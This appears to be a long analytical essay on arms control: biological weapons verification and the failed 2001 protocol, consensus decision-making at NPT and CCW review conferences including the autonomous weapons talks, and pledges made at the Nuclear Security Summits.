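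In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson did not get access to the city until 1992. The team established that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site on the same day. Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted that year that the military had been responsible.

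The Soviet Union filed annual declarations from the first round in 1987, but none disclosed its offensive programme. Western governments learned the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Russia used the declaration form on past activities to acknowledge an offensive programme that had lasted until March of that year, but Washington and London considered the account incomplete.

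The Soviet Union built up the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a party to the treaty that banned such weapons, and the programme ran for most of two decades before anyone outside could prove that it existed.

### The exchange of visits in the 1990s

Pasechnik's defection led to visits that came close to inspection. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts delayed them and denied any offensive work, but the visitors saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine work, including a chamber for testing how germs survive an explosion. Soviet experts toured American sites that December. One of them was Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who later emigrated to the United States. He wrote that he had seen no sign of an American weapons programme and that his superiors wanted a report of one anyway.

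In September 1992 the three governments agreed that each could visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff. Visits to military sites were to follow. Western teams went to several more Russian facilities, and Russian teams visited sites including American plants owned by the drug company Pfizer. But the governments could not agree on rules for military sites. Russia insisted on strict reciprocity and used the visits to press its own accusations. The visits stopped in 1994, and the talks on rules gradually ended over the next two years. Western experts never entered the Russian military's main biological institutes. The US State Department still assesses in its annual compliance reports that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

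We can learn more about biological inspection from these visits than from any theoretical argument, although there were very few of them. Trained visitors could recognise a plant that did not fit its declared purpose. But they had a defector's information to guide them, and they found suspicious capacity rather than weapons. Access lasted only while Moscow badly wanted Western goodwill.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

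While the visits were under way, the convention's members began to consider inspections for all of them. A group of government experts listed 21 possible verification measures in 1993 and concluded that some of them would strengthen the convention. Another group began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. By the spring of 2001, the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

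The text would have required states to declare their biological defence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and certain other facilities. A new international organisation would have made random visits to declared sites. A member that suspected a breach could have asked for an investigation, which might have included places the accused state had not declared.

On 25 July 2001 the Bush administration's negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text and that no redrafting would fix it. The negotiations stopped within weeks. American opposition was decisive, but the other governments had not reached final agreement either. Guthrie reported that Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who took part in the last stages and now chairs the convention's working group, recalled that members remained far apart on many fundamental issues. The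 Obama administration also declined to reopen talks on the protocol in 2009.

The American case rested on three claims.

**Inspectors would miss cheating.** A biological weapons plant can be small, it can look like a legitimate one, and its staff can clean it quickly. A state that wanted to cheat would be unlikely to do so at a site it had declared. The Pentagon had some evidence for this from a project called Bacchus. Its contractors bought commercial equipment and assembled a small plant in Nevada that could have made anthrax, partly to find out whether anyone would notice.

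Supporters of the protocol replied that visits could be useful without finding a weapon. If a state has to give visitors a consistent account of its best laboratories, it can no longer use them freely for weapons, and moving the work elsewhere costs money and risks exposure. Guthrie adds that routine visits give governments a reason to keep their declarations accurate. Supporters could also point to Iraq. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors found that it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk. It admitted putting them into weapons only in August, after a senior official defected. But the inspectors in Iraq had powers that the protocol would not have given them, and they still needed four years.

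**Inspectors would expose secrets.** A drug company's most valuable property may be a strain of bacteria and the exact conditions in which it grows. American drug companies lobbied against random visits because a visitor with a sampling kit could carry both away. The government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times reported on Bacchus and other classified defence projects, one of which had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such work secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol.

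Supporters of the draft protocol replied that chemical inspectors already work in commercial plants under rules that protect the owner's secrets. The protocol went further and let the host state decide what visitors on a random visit could see, a limit that the American delegation itself had wanted. This answers much of the worry about trade secrets, but it strengthens the first objection, that the protocol would not catch violators, because a host that can hide a patented process can also hide an illegal one. I think the real difficulty was the conflict between catching violators and protecting trade secrets, since nobody in 2001 had a design that did both well.

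If inspectors visited a cheating state and found nothing, their report would give false assurance. Other governments might relax, and the state could cite the report in its defence.

How serious this is depends on how governments interpret a clean report. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a state is cheating, and that inspectors would catch a cheat 20% of the time and never accuse an innocent state. Out of 1,000 such states, 100 would be cheating and inspectors would miss 80 of them. The 980 states with clean reports would include those 80 cheats, or about 8%. A careful government should barely change its view after a clean report, and would be misled only if it treated 8% as nearly zero. Politicians do sometimes make that mistake, and a treaty organisation has an interest in presenting its visits as meaningful. But governments can also be falsely reassured without inspections,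 as the Soviet declarations showed.

The three claims make a good case that the protocol could not have given high confidence in compliance, but they do not show that it would have been worse than nothing, as the decision required. Guthrie describes the underlying question of how much verification is enough as one of policy. He observes that doubling the money spent on verification does not double the confidence it gives.

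### The working group since 2022

For two decades after 2001, members could not even agree to discuss verification properly. In December 2022, a review conference set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. The conference also decided to develop two new bodies, called "mechanisms", and asked the working group to recommend how to set them up.

The first body would advise on science. A large review group, open to all members, would work alongside a reporting committee of up to 25 experts, and temporary groups could take up particular subjects. The second body would handle cooperation and assistance. Poorer members would use it to seek help with laboratories, training or disease surveillance, and a voluntary fund would pay for some of this. The second body matters greatly to developing countries because the convention promises them access to biology for peaceful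 purposes as well as banning weapons.

The group had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, but its December session closed without a final report (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). The chairman then tracked progress by colouring the draft green where delegates had agreed the text in formal session and yellow where they had agreed it only informally. The share of text in either colour rose from about 60% to 75% during a week in February 2026. It reached 93.5% by the end of the August session (CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, 2026).

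Agreement may be further away than the percentage suggests. Delegates accepted each green paragraph on the assumption that they would later accept the whole document, and if they don't, none of the paragraphs will bind anyone. They also settled the easy paragraphs first. In August, some governments refused in the formal session to confirm wording that delegates had accepted in informal talks, which openly irritated the chairman.

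The hardest dispute is about trade. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment or materials, while exporters want the final say over sales that might help a weapons programme. Governments have held these positions for decades, and the World Health Organization's talks on sharing pathogen samples involve similar disputes over access. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists transfer controls among the deeply contested issues left after August. Members also disagree about how much power their annual meeting should have and who may pay into the assistance fund.

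Because the group works by consensus, any one government can block the result. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the great majority broadly supported the draft. The United States has also obstructed parts of the draft. It questioned the phrase "legally-binding" in the passage on verification and opposed letting non-member donors, such as the European Union, contribute to the fund.

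UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the group's last session for 7–11 December 2026, so the outcome is still open in early December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he remained optimistic but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". A review conference in 2027 would have to approve the recommendations before either body could start work.

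Even complete success in December would not produce inspectors. Under the draft, the 2027 conference would create another working group to examine possible verification measures. Members have not agreed on what that group should cover. In February the United States wanted it to concentrate on the articles that ban weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some of them would include the promise of peaceful cooperation. The two mechanisms would be worth having, particularly the scientific one, since biology has changed a great deal since the experts' study of 1993, but the convention's main gap, the lack of inspection, would remain as it was in 2001.

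### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was surprising because the United States had rejected the protocol. He gave no details of how the system would work.

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged other members to spend less time analysing the proposal and more time using the political opening. Responsible Statecraft also saw a chance to cooperate with Russia on a problem separate from the war in Ukraine. This makes diplomatic sense because the United States had rarely shown interest in any kind of verification, but the technical doubts are substantial.

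An AI system could compare a state's declarations with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and outbreak reports, and flag inconsistencies. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that this could build trust by improving how members collect and interpret information, but could not create a verification regime members have not agreed to. Guthrie adds that governments might have to train a shared system on classified material, which could then leak, and that they may not trust its conclusions if nobody can see how it reached them.

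Violations are also rare, so even an accurate system would flag mostly innocent laboratories. Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories, ten of which are doing illegal work. A system that judged 99% of laboratories correctly would flag the ten guilty ones and about 100 innocent ones. Telling them apart would require visiting all 110, and the convention has no inspectors. Real accuracy would probably be much lower, since there are so few known cases of secret weapons work for a system to learn from.

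The public follow-up has been modest. During the August 2026 session, the United States and Germany held a lunchtime event on AI tools for the convention. The programme, published by UNODA, listed a discussion of near-term practical uses, with more ambitious ones to follow once the models are more mature and better data exist. Researchers in Hamburg are testing whether an AI model can detect when someone replaces the bacteria in an industrial process with a harmful strain, without revealing the company's confidential information. UNIDIR describes that work as early-stage. If it succeeds, it might ease the old conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets, though only in plants whose owners agree to install the monitor.

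### Why biological weapons did not spread

Biological weapons did not become as widespread over the past half-century as many commentators had feared, and CBW Events gives the convention a major part of the credit.

The convention cannot explain all of the decline, because part of it came earlier. Britain gave up its offensive programme in the 1950s, and President Nixon ended the American one in 1969, three years before the treaty opened for signature. Nixon's advisers thought that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Such weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, so a general who can get nuclear or accurate conventional weapons has few reasons to want them. Turning germs into a working weapon is also harder than growing them. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over Tokyo in 1993 was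 a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody died.

Low military value cannot be the whole explanation, however, because some governments evidently thought biological weapons were worth having. The Soviet Union built an enormous biological programme even though it had thousands of nuclear weapons. South Africa also had both kinds of weapon. It ratified the convention in 1975 and later ran Project Coast, a secret programme with about 20 scientists and 145 employees at its height, according to Daily Maverick's *Peace-driven science rises from the ashes of apartheid-era bioterrorism* (2026). Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, by which time it had filled bombs and missile warheads with germs and toxins.

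The count of programmes may also be too low. Outsiders learned of the Soviet programme from a defector and of the full extent of Iraq's after a war, and many of Project Coast's records are destroyed or missing. With no inspectors, a small programme in a stable country could have stayed hidden. The evidence that biological weapons did not spread is therefore weaker than it is for nuclear weapons, which require large plants and usually a test.

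The convention probably did make some difference. States that cheated had to hide their work, which made it more expensive and kept it out of ordinary military planning. The treaty also gave Washington and London a legal basis for pressing Moscow after 1989, and it made it harder for the United States to restart its own programme when it learned about the Soviet one. The convention had these effects without inspection, but it worked best on governments that had little interest in the weapons, and it did not stop the Soviet Union, which wanted them most.

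## Decision by consensus in treaty conferences

Most arms control conferences, including those that review the NPT, decide by consensus, as the working group on biological weapons does. This means a conference adopts a text only if no participating state objects.

### Consensus, unanimity and majority voting

Consensus is easier to reach than unanimity. Under unanimity, every state must vote in favour, so a single abstention defeats a proposal. Under consensus, the chair asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declares the text adopted. Governments can let through a text they dislike, and they often state their reservations afterwards. Under majority voting, the losing side can object without stopping the decision.

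Suppose 100 states consider a proposal that 70 support and 30 dislike. If the 30 keep quiet, the proposal passes by consensus, although it would fail under a unanimity rule. If one of them objects, the proposal fails, although it would still pass by a two-thirds vote. Under consensus, the outcome depends much more on how strongly the most opposed government feels than on how many governments support the proposal.

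NPT review conferences can make decisions by a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, but their rules of procedure first require delegates to make every effort to reach consensus and then pause for 48 hours. No review conference has adopted its final document by vote. Much of the document consists of requests to the five nuclear-weapon states, and outvoting them would achieve little because only they can carry out those requests.

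### How a draft moves through a review conference

The parties to the NPT hold a review conference about every five years, usually for four weeks. They must first agree on an agenda, and in 2005 disputes over the agenda and timetable took up more than two of the four weeks. Committees then take up disarmament, non-proliferation and civilian nuclear energy. The president of the conference, a diplomat from one of the member states, combines the results into one draft and revises it after private talks with delegations.

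A state can object at any stage, but late objections do more damage. When a state objects early, the conference president usually removes a sentence or a paragraph to save the rest of the document. An objection on the last day can prevent the conference from adopting the document at all.

The president has some power over a lone objector. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, explains that when the president formally proposes a draft, any state that opposes it must say so publicly. Few governments want to be seen as the only one blocking agreement. The president can also withhold the draft, in which case no state has formally blocked it.

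### What the conferences of 1995, 2000 and 2010 agreed

The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and the 1995 conference had to decide whether to extend it. The treaty let a majority of the parties make that decision. More than 100 of them, a clear majority, sponsored a proposal to make the treaty permanent. Opponents knew they would lose a vote, so the conference adopted the extension without one. In return, the non-nuclear states obtained a set of disarmament principles, a stronger review process and a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

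In 2000 the parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. In 2010 they adopted a plan of 64 actions. The table compares some of the more specific promises with what followed.

| Year | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Complete a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 | Text finished and adopted in 1996, but still not in force |
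| 1995 | Negotiate an end to producing nuclear material for weapons | A few weeks of talks in 1998 and no treaty |
| 2000 | Preserve and strengthen the ABM Treaty | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| 2000 | Bring START II, a US–Russian arms reduction treaty, into force | It never took effect |
| 2010 | Bring its successor New START into force | In force from 2011 until it expired in February 2026 |
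| 2010 | Hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | Not held; the UN opened a separate one in 2019 without Israel or the United States |

Compliance was poor, and there is little sign of an effect even where states complied. The United States and Russia cut their arsenals a great deal after 1995, but through their own agreements, and they had signed New START a month before the 2010 conference opened. The test ban deadline is the commitment most likely to have had a real effect. Negotiations had begun in 1994, and the deadline let the non-nuclear states hold the five nuclear powers to a date.

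### Why the last three conferences failed

In 2015 the United States, supported by Britain and Canada, rejected a plan to call the overdue Middle East conference by a fixed date. In 2022 Russia objected to passages about Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its troops had seized. Russia was alone that year, but several countries were prepared to hold up agreement in 2026, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

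The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft early to leave more time for bargaining. He said he produced four versions (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The text shrank from 13 pages to eight, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

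Much of the lost text concerned disarmament. The first draft had called disarmament urgent and criticised the expansion and modernisation of arsenals. It had also mentioned a successor to New START, a halt to producing nuclear material for weapons, a policy of not using nuclear weapons first, and human control over nuclear weapons. By the last version, Viet had removed or weakened all of this. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) says the five nuclear-weapon states methodically forced out any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations. He directs a group that campaigns for arms control, but the UN summary confirms the deletions, and Chatham House also attributes the loss of the negotiation language to those states.

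The remaining text called for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions". The treaty already obliges its members to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, as the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) notes. The draft therefore asked the nuclear powers for less on this subject than they had accepted when they joined the treaty.

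Other deletions protected particular governments. Viet dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme and another on safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected. He also cut a passage on stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries, a practice several Western European states had defended.

At midnight before the final day, one passage was still bracketed as disputed. It called in general terms for states to comply with safeguards and ended by stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on criticising Iran by name. Iran refused and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

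Iran had already accepted almost the same wording in its 2015 nuclear deal with the major powers, where it affirmed that it would never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The 2026 dispute therefore seems to have been more about a text that would single out Iran and omit the attacks than about Iran's obligations under the treaty.

Viet could have put the draft forward and made one side object in public. He said afterwards that he wanted to stay neutral, and that "no one" had blocked consensus because he had never presented the document. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the text and accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Kimball puts more of the blame on the United States for insisting on the sentence. Both accounts fit the known facts, since either government could have ended this dispute by giving way. The document might still have failed,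 because South Korea and Japan were unhappy that it did not mention North Korea.

The United States then proposed adopting seven paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it. The loss was modest because the text had already been weakened. Earlier drafts had required the nuclear-weapon states to discuss their national reports with other members in every five-year cycle. According to Elbahtimy, the last draft required this only in the next cycle, in a "private plenary" that would probably have excluded international organisations and campaigners.

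### The talks on autonomous weapons

Six months later, another conference reached consensus by leaving its main question open. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs through a series of protocols. Its 128 parties have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

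They were under pressure from the General Assembly, where states vote by majority. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with nine abstentions. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China and Iran abstained.

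The CCW's review conference met in Geneva on 16 November. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted the work finished within a year. The United States preferred a five-year process that would end in a non-binding document.

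According to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on 21 November. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president explained that it settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". A group of government experts now has two years to work out an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews.

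This is still more than the previous review conference achieved. In 2021 the parties gave the experts ten days of meetings to consider proposals and "possible measures", according to Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. The parties have now agreed that there should be an instrument, but any of them can still block its adoption in 2028, and by then armies will have had two more years to build these weapons into their plans.

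The Geneva conference also failed to do its ordinary job of reviewing how the parties were carrying out the existing convention. Russia fought over the rules of procedure, which Excélsior describes as an attempt to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine. The dispute forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Similar tactics had already made the CCW hard to run. A year earlier, Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) noted that it was difficult to find any delegation willing to chair the conference.

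### Does consensus make these forums useless?

Critics argue that because any state can block a decision, and the states whose conduct matters most have the strongest reason to do so, only empty texts pass. A campaigner quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some governments of "weaponizing" the consensus rule in the CCW.

Any state can formally block a draft, and Iran's part in 2026 shows that a government need not be a great power to do so. But governments object less often than the rule allows. If each of 190 states had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a draft, it would pass only about 15% of the time. Of the eleven NPT review conferences, four adopted an agreed review of the treaty (1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010), and the 1995 conference adopted the extension. A state may oppose a passage for weeks and then decide that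 it is not worth a public veto. In 2026 the United States tried to delete the passage supporting the test-ban treaty, but it said it would accept the draft even after most other members insisted on keeping the passage.

The claim about who blocks consensus fits the recent cases fairly well. Russia in 2022 and Iran in 2026 objected to text about their own conduct, and the United States and Russia are both developing autonomous weapons. But the 1990 NPT conference failed largely because Mexico, which has no nuclear weapons, held out for a stronger commitment to a test ban, and in 2015 the United States was mainly protecting Israel, which is not a party to the treaty. Still, a list of vetoes understates the influence of the nuclear powers, because by the last day of the 2026 conference they had already obtained most of the deletions they wanted.

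Treaty conferences can adopt substantive texts by consensus. The 1995 extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a 25-year treaty permanent. In the same year, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted by consensus a binding ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had fielded them on any scale. China, Russia and the United States have all joined the ban. The 13 disarmament steps agreed in 2000 were specific enough for anyone to see that the United States broke one of them in 2002, so the failure was one of compliance.

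The blinding-laser ban was easier to agree on than most because armies had little need of the weapon and could keep lasers for aiming and measuring distance. Several major powers, by contrast, are investing heavily in autonomous weapons. The critics are right about cases like this, where a powerful state badly wants to keep what the proposed rule would forbid.

A majority vote might not do better in those cases. Under general treaty law, a treaty binds only the states that have consented to it, so the 163 states that voted for negotiations cannot impose the result on the United States or Russia. The General Assembly has passed a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons every year for 33 years. The latest went through committee by 150 votes to 7, with China and Russia against and the United States and France abstaining, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke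 Abolition Resolution* (2026). Such votes record which states object, but they do not remove any weapons.

Defenders of the NPT also point out that the treaty's legal obligations remain when a conference fails, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded reporters in May. Inspectors work under safeguards agreements, which do not depend on a final document. Elbahtimy calls this argument "self-soothing", because a treaty also depends on its members continuing to believe and invest in it.

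The record so far gives him only limited support. The 2005 conference failed badly and the next one succeeded, and no state has left the treaty over a failed review. But there had never been three failures in a row before. The next conference is in 2031, 21 years after members last agreed on a document, and by then non-nuclear states may have less patience with a bargain in which they keep their side and see no disarmament negotiations. The damage would be slow, and outsiders might not see it until a government began to reconsider its membership.

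### Ways around a veto

In August 1996 India blocked the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva negotiating body that works by consensus. Australia took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including India, have ratified it, so any one of them can still block it. Eight of them have never ratified it, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

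The treaty has still been useful. Its monitoring stations are running, and when the review conference met in 2026, none of the five nuclear-weapon states had announced a nuclear test since 1996, though the United States accuses China of a secret one in 2020. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea began testing in 2006. None of the three has signed the treaty.

In 2017, supporters of disarmament negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and adopted it by 122 votes to 1. It bans nuclear weapons outright for its members, now more than 70 states. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined since, so the treaty has not directly removed any warheads. Its supporters hope it will make the weapons less acceptable over time, but that effect would be hard to measure and is not yet visible in the size of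 arsenals.

Some governments and campaigners want to take a similar approach to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) cites the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the CCW. Most countries joined the 1997 landmine treaty, and many destroyed their stocks, but the United States, Russia, China and India stayed out. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it, pointing to the threat from Russia. A ban can change what its members do even without the main military powers, but it is weakest where a member borders one of them.

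Supporters of the CCW process could answer that it at least keeps Russia and the United States in the talks, but this can also be a way of delaying matters. When the CCW adopted a long mandate in 2023, Stop Killer Robots suspected in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the mandate's backers wanted to keep the subject away from the General Assembly, where they had no veto.

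Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can override an objection without leaving the treaty. Their annual conference first seeks consensus. If that fails, the chair waits 24 hours and then lets members decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Members used this rule to let the OPCW identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, and again in 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. Both decisions took effect although Russia opposed them.

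One drawback of the votes was that members also began to vote on the agency's budget, which they had usually settled by consensus. But Russia could not claim that the others had invented the procedure, because it had ratified a convention that contained it. The Montreal Protocol likewise lets its parties tighten existing limits by a vote. Governments accepted these rules before they knew which decisions they would lose, and persuading them now would be much harder. The CCW's members could in practice adopt such a rule only by consensus.

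## National pledges at the Nuclear Security Summits

A government can make promises about its own conduct even when other countries object to a joint text. President Barack Obama built four summits on nuclear security around such promises between 2010 and 2016. Nuclear security means protecting nuclear material from thieves and terrorists, whereas IAEA safeguards address the risk that the state itself will divert the material. In a speech in Prague in April 2009, Obama called for an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years.

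### Pledges, treaty duties and communiqués

A national pledge is a state's public promise about its own actions. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) describes the pledges as politically but not legally binding. A leader who broke a pledge could expect awkward questions at the next meeting, but no lawsuit or sanctions.

Highly enriched uranium (HEU) illustrates how a national pledge differs from a communiqué or a treaty. Many countries used HEU to fuel research reactors, and a terrorist group could make a crude bomb from it. In 2010 all the participants agreed on a communiqué that encouraged states to convert such reactors to low-enriched fuel "where feasible". Every government had to accept the wording, so it committed none of them to a particular reactor or date. Ukraine, by contrast, pledged to give up all its HEU by 2012. The Convention on the Physical Protection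 of Nuclear Material legally requires its members to protect the material but does not limit how much they keep.

Voluntary pledges are better suited to nuclear security than to most subjects. Tobey (2016), in *Descending From the Summit*, points out that a state does not fall behind its rivals by guarding its own material better. It becomes somewhat safer whatever they do, so it lacks the temptation to cheat that drives an arms race. The main obstacles are cost, bureaucracy and complacency. Tobey cites a survey in which security officials in many countries still considered nuclear theft or sabotage implausible.

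### How the four summits worked

| Summit | Countries | National pledges | Group pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, April 2010 | 47 | more than 70 | none |
| Seoul, March 2012 | 53 | more than 100 | 13 |
| The Hague, March 2014 | 53 | more than 100 | 14 |
| Washington, March–April 2016 | 52 | about 90 to more than 100 | 13 or 21 |

Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations, writes in an essay in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) that the organisers wanted a group small enough to get something done and varied enough for other countries to respect the results. Most of the invited countries held material that could be used in a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan came although they had never joined the NPT, but the United States did not invite Iran or North Korea (Loukianova, *Improving Nuclear Security*). South Korea added six countries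 to the guest list in 2012.

Each government appointed a senior official, known as a sherpa, to prepare its leader and negotiate with the other sherpas. These officials spent months on each communiqué, so the leaders had little left to bargain over. The leaders also had little time for discussion, since 47 of them speaking for ten minutes each would have taken nearly eight hours. At the last two summits, the leaders worked through an imaginary emergency together, and the one in The Hague involved a radioactive device.

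American officials encouraged every delegation to bring a national pledge, which they called a "house gift", to the 2010 summit. The pledges varied widely. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*, Norway promised the IAEA's nuclear security fund $3.3 million over four years, while Canada promised to return a large amount of spent highly enriched uranium fuel to the United States. Leaders expected to report on their progress at the next summit, held in Seoul in 2012. Before that summit, governments rejected a common reporting format, and some objected to reporting on voluntary promises at all. Even so, more than 90% of the participants published a report in 2012 and again in 2014, each in its own format.

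The Seoul summit introduced the "gift basket", a pledge by a group of states. Any participant could draft one and invite others to sign, and between three and about 40 states signed each one. A government could decline to sign but could not stop others from doing so.

The baskets also varied in quality. In 2014, 35 countries promised to write the IAEA's security recommendations into their national rules and to invite outside experts to review their arrangements. China, India and Jordan joined them in 2016. Other baskets mostly described work already under way in other forums. The Arms Control Association counted 21 baskets in 2016, while Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit* counted 13.

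### What states promised and delivered

Kutchesfahani and colleagues count more than 935 commitments by the 53 participants, or about 18 per country. But their own figures for the four summits add up to only a little more than 370, and the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2016) gives a total of about 350 national pledges.

The larger number seems to include things that states reported doing as well as things they promised. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, where two of the study's three authors worked, called the 935 "actions" when it announced the study. The study drew mainly on governments' own progress reports, and its profile of Argentina lists hosting a planning meeting for the Seoul summit. The figure is therefore a better measure of how active governments were than of how many promises they kept.

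In a March 2016 fact sheet, the White House said that participants had carried out over three-quarters of the roughly 260 pledges from the first three summits, though The American Presidency Project's version of the fact sheet has "nearly three-quarters". The Arms Control Association counts 67 pledges from 2010 and says that states had completed about 80% of them before the Seoul summit. Cann and colleagues count 60 and put the share at more than 90%. Both calculations give about 54 completed pledges, so the difference is probably in what each source counted as a pledge.

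This is a good record of compliance, but governments chose their own promises. The objection that Downs and colleagues raised against treaties applies more strongly here, since a state could promise what it already planned to do.

According to the White House, countries removed or diluted highly enriched uranium and plutonium from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, enough for over 150 nuclear weapons. Estimates of the total weight range from 1,500 kg (Cann and colleagues) to more than 3,000 kg (Tobey). The largest single removal took over 500 kg from a research facility in Japan, which pledged the removal in 2014 and completed it in 2016.

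Tobey puts the world's stock at 1,366 tonnes of HEU and 507 tonnes of separated plutonium. Three tonnes is less than 0.2% of that, and about 1% of the material outside military programmes. But these percentages understate the benefit, because a thief needs only one badly guarded building, and emptying a building leaves nothing there to steal.

Kutchesfahani and colleagues report that only 22 countries still had weapons-usable material by 2018, down from more than 50. Most of that fall came before the summits. Loukianova dates the figure of 50 to the early 1990s and says that 16 countries and Taiwan gave up all their material between 1992 and 2009. Cann and colleagues count 32 countries with such material in 2010 and 24 at the end of 2015.

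The summits also helped to bring an amendment to the physical protection convention into force. The convention originally dealt mainly with civilian nuclear material in international transport. In 2005 its parties agreed to extend it to domestic use, storage and transport, but two-thirds of them had to ratify the amendment before it could take effect. Leaders at the Seoul summit hoped to reach that number by 2014, but the amendment did not take effect until 8 May 2016. The White House counted over 80 new ratifications since 2009.

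### Ukraine's highly enriched uranium

Ukraine had inherited HEU at several Soviet research sites, and American officials had tried for years to persuade it to give the material up. In April 2010 President Viktor Yanukovych announced that his country would do so by the next summit and remove half by the end of the year. The United States agreed to build a new research facility in Kharkiv in return.

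At the end of December 2010, more than 50 kg of unused fuel left for Russia. The last shipment left in March 2012, days before the leaders met in Seoul. The White House describes the total as enough for four bombs.

Two years later Russia seized Crimea, where one of the research reactors stood, and war began in eastern Ukraine. Any HEU left at these sites would have been much harder to protect or remove. The summit gave Ukraine a deadline for removing it, but the deal also included the new facility, so the deadline alone doesn't explain the removal.

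### What the summits left out

About 83% of the world's HEU and separated plutonium is in military hands, as weapons, submarine fuel or stockpiles. The communiqués affirmed that states were responsible for securing this material but called for no specific measures. Before the last summit, Switzerland openly pressed for wider coverage and the United States quietly tried to organise a gift basket among nuclear-armed states (Gill, 2020, *Coming Full Circle*), but neither effort succeeded.

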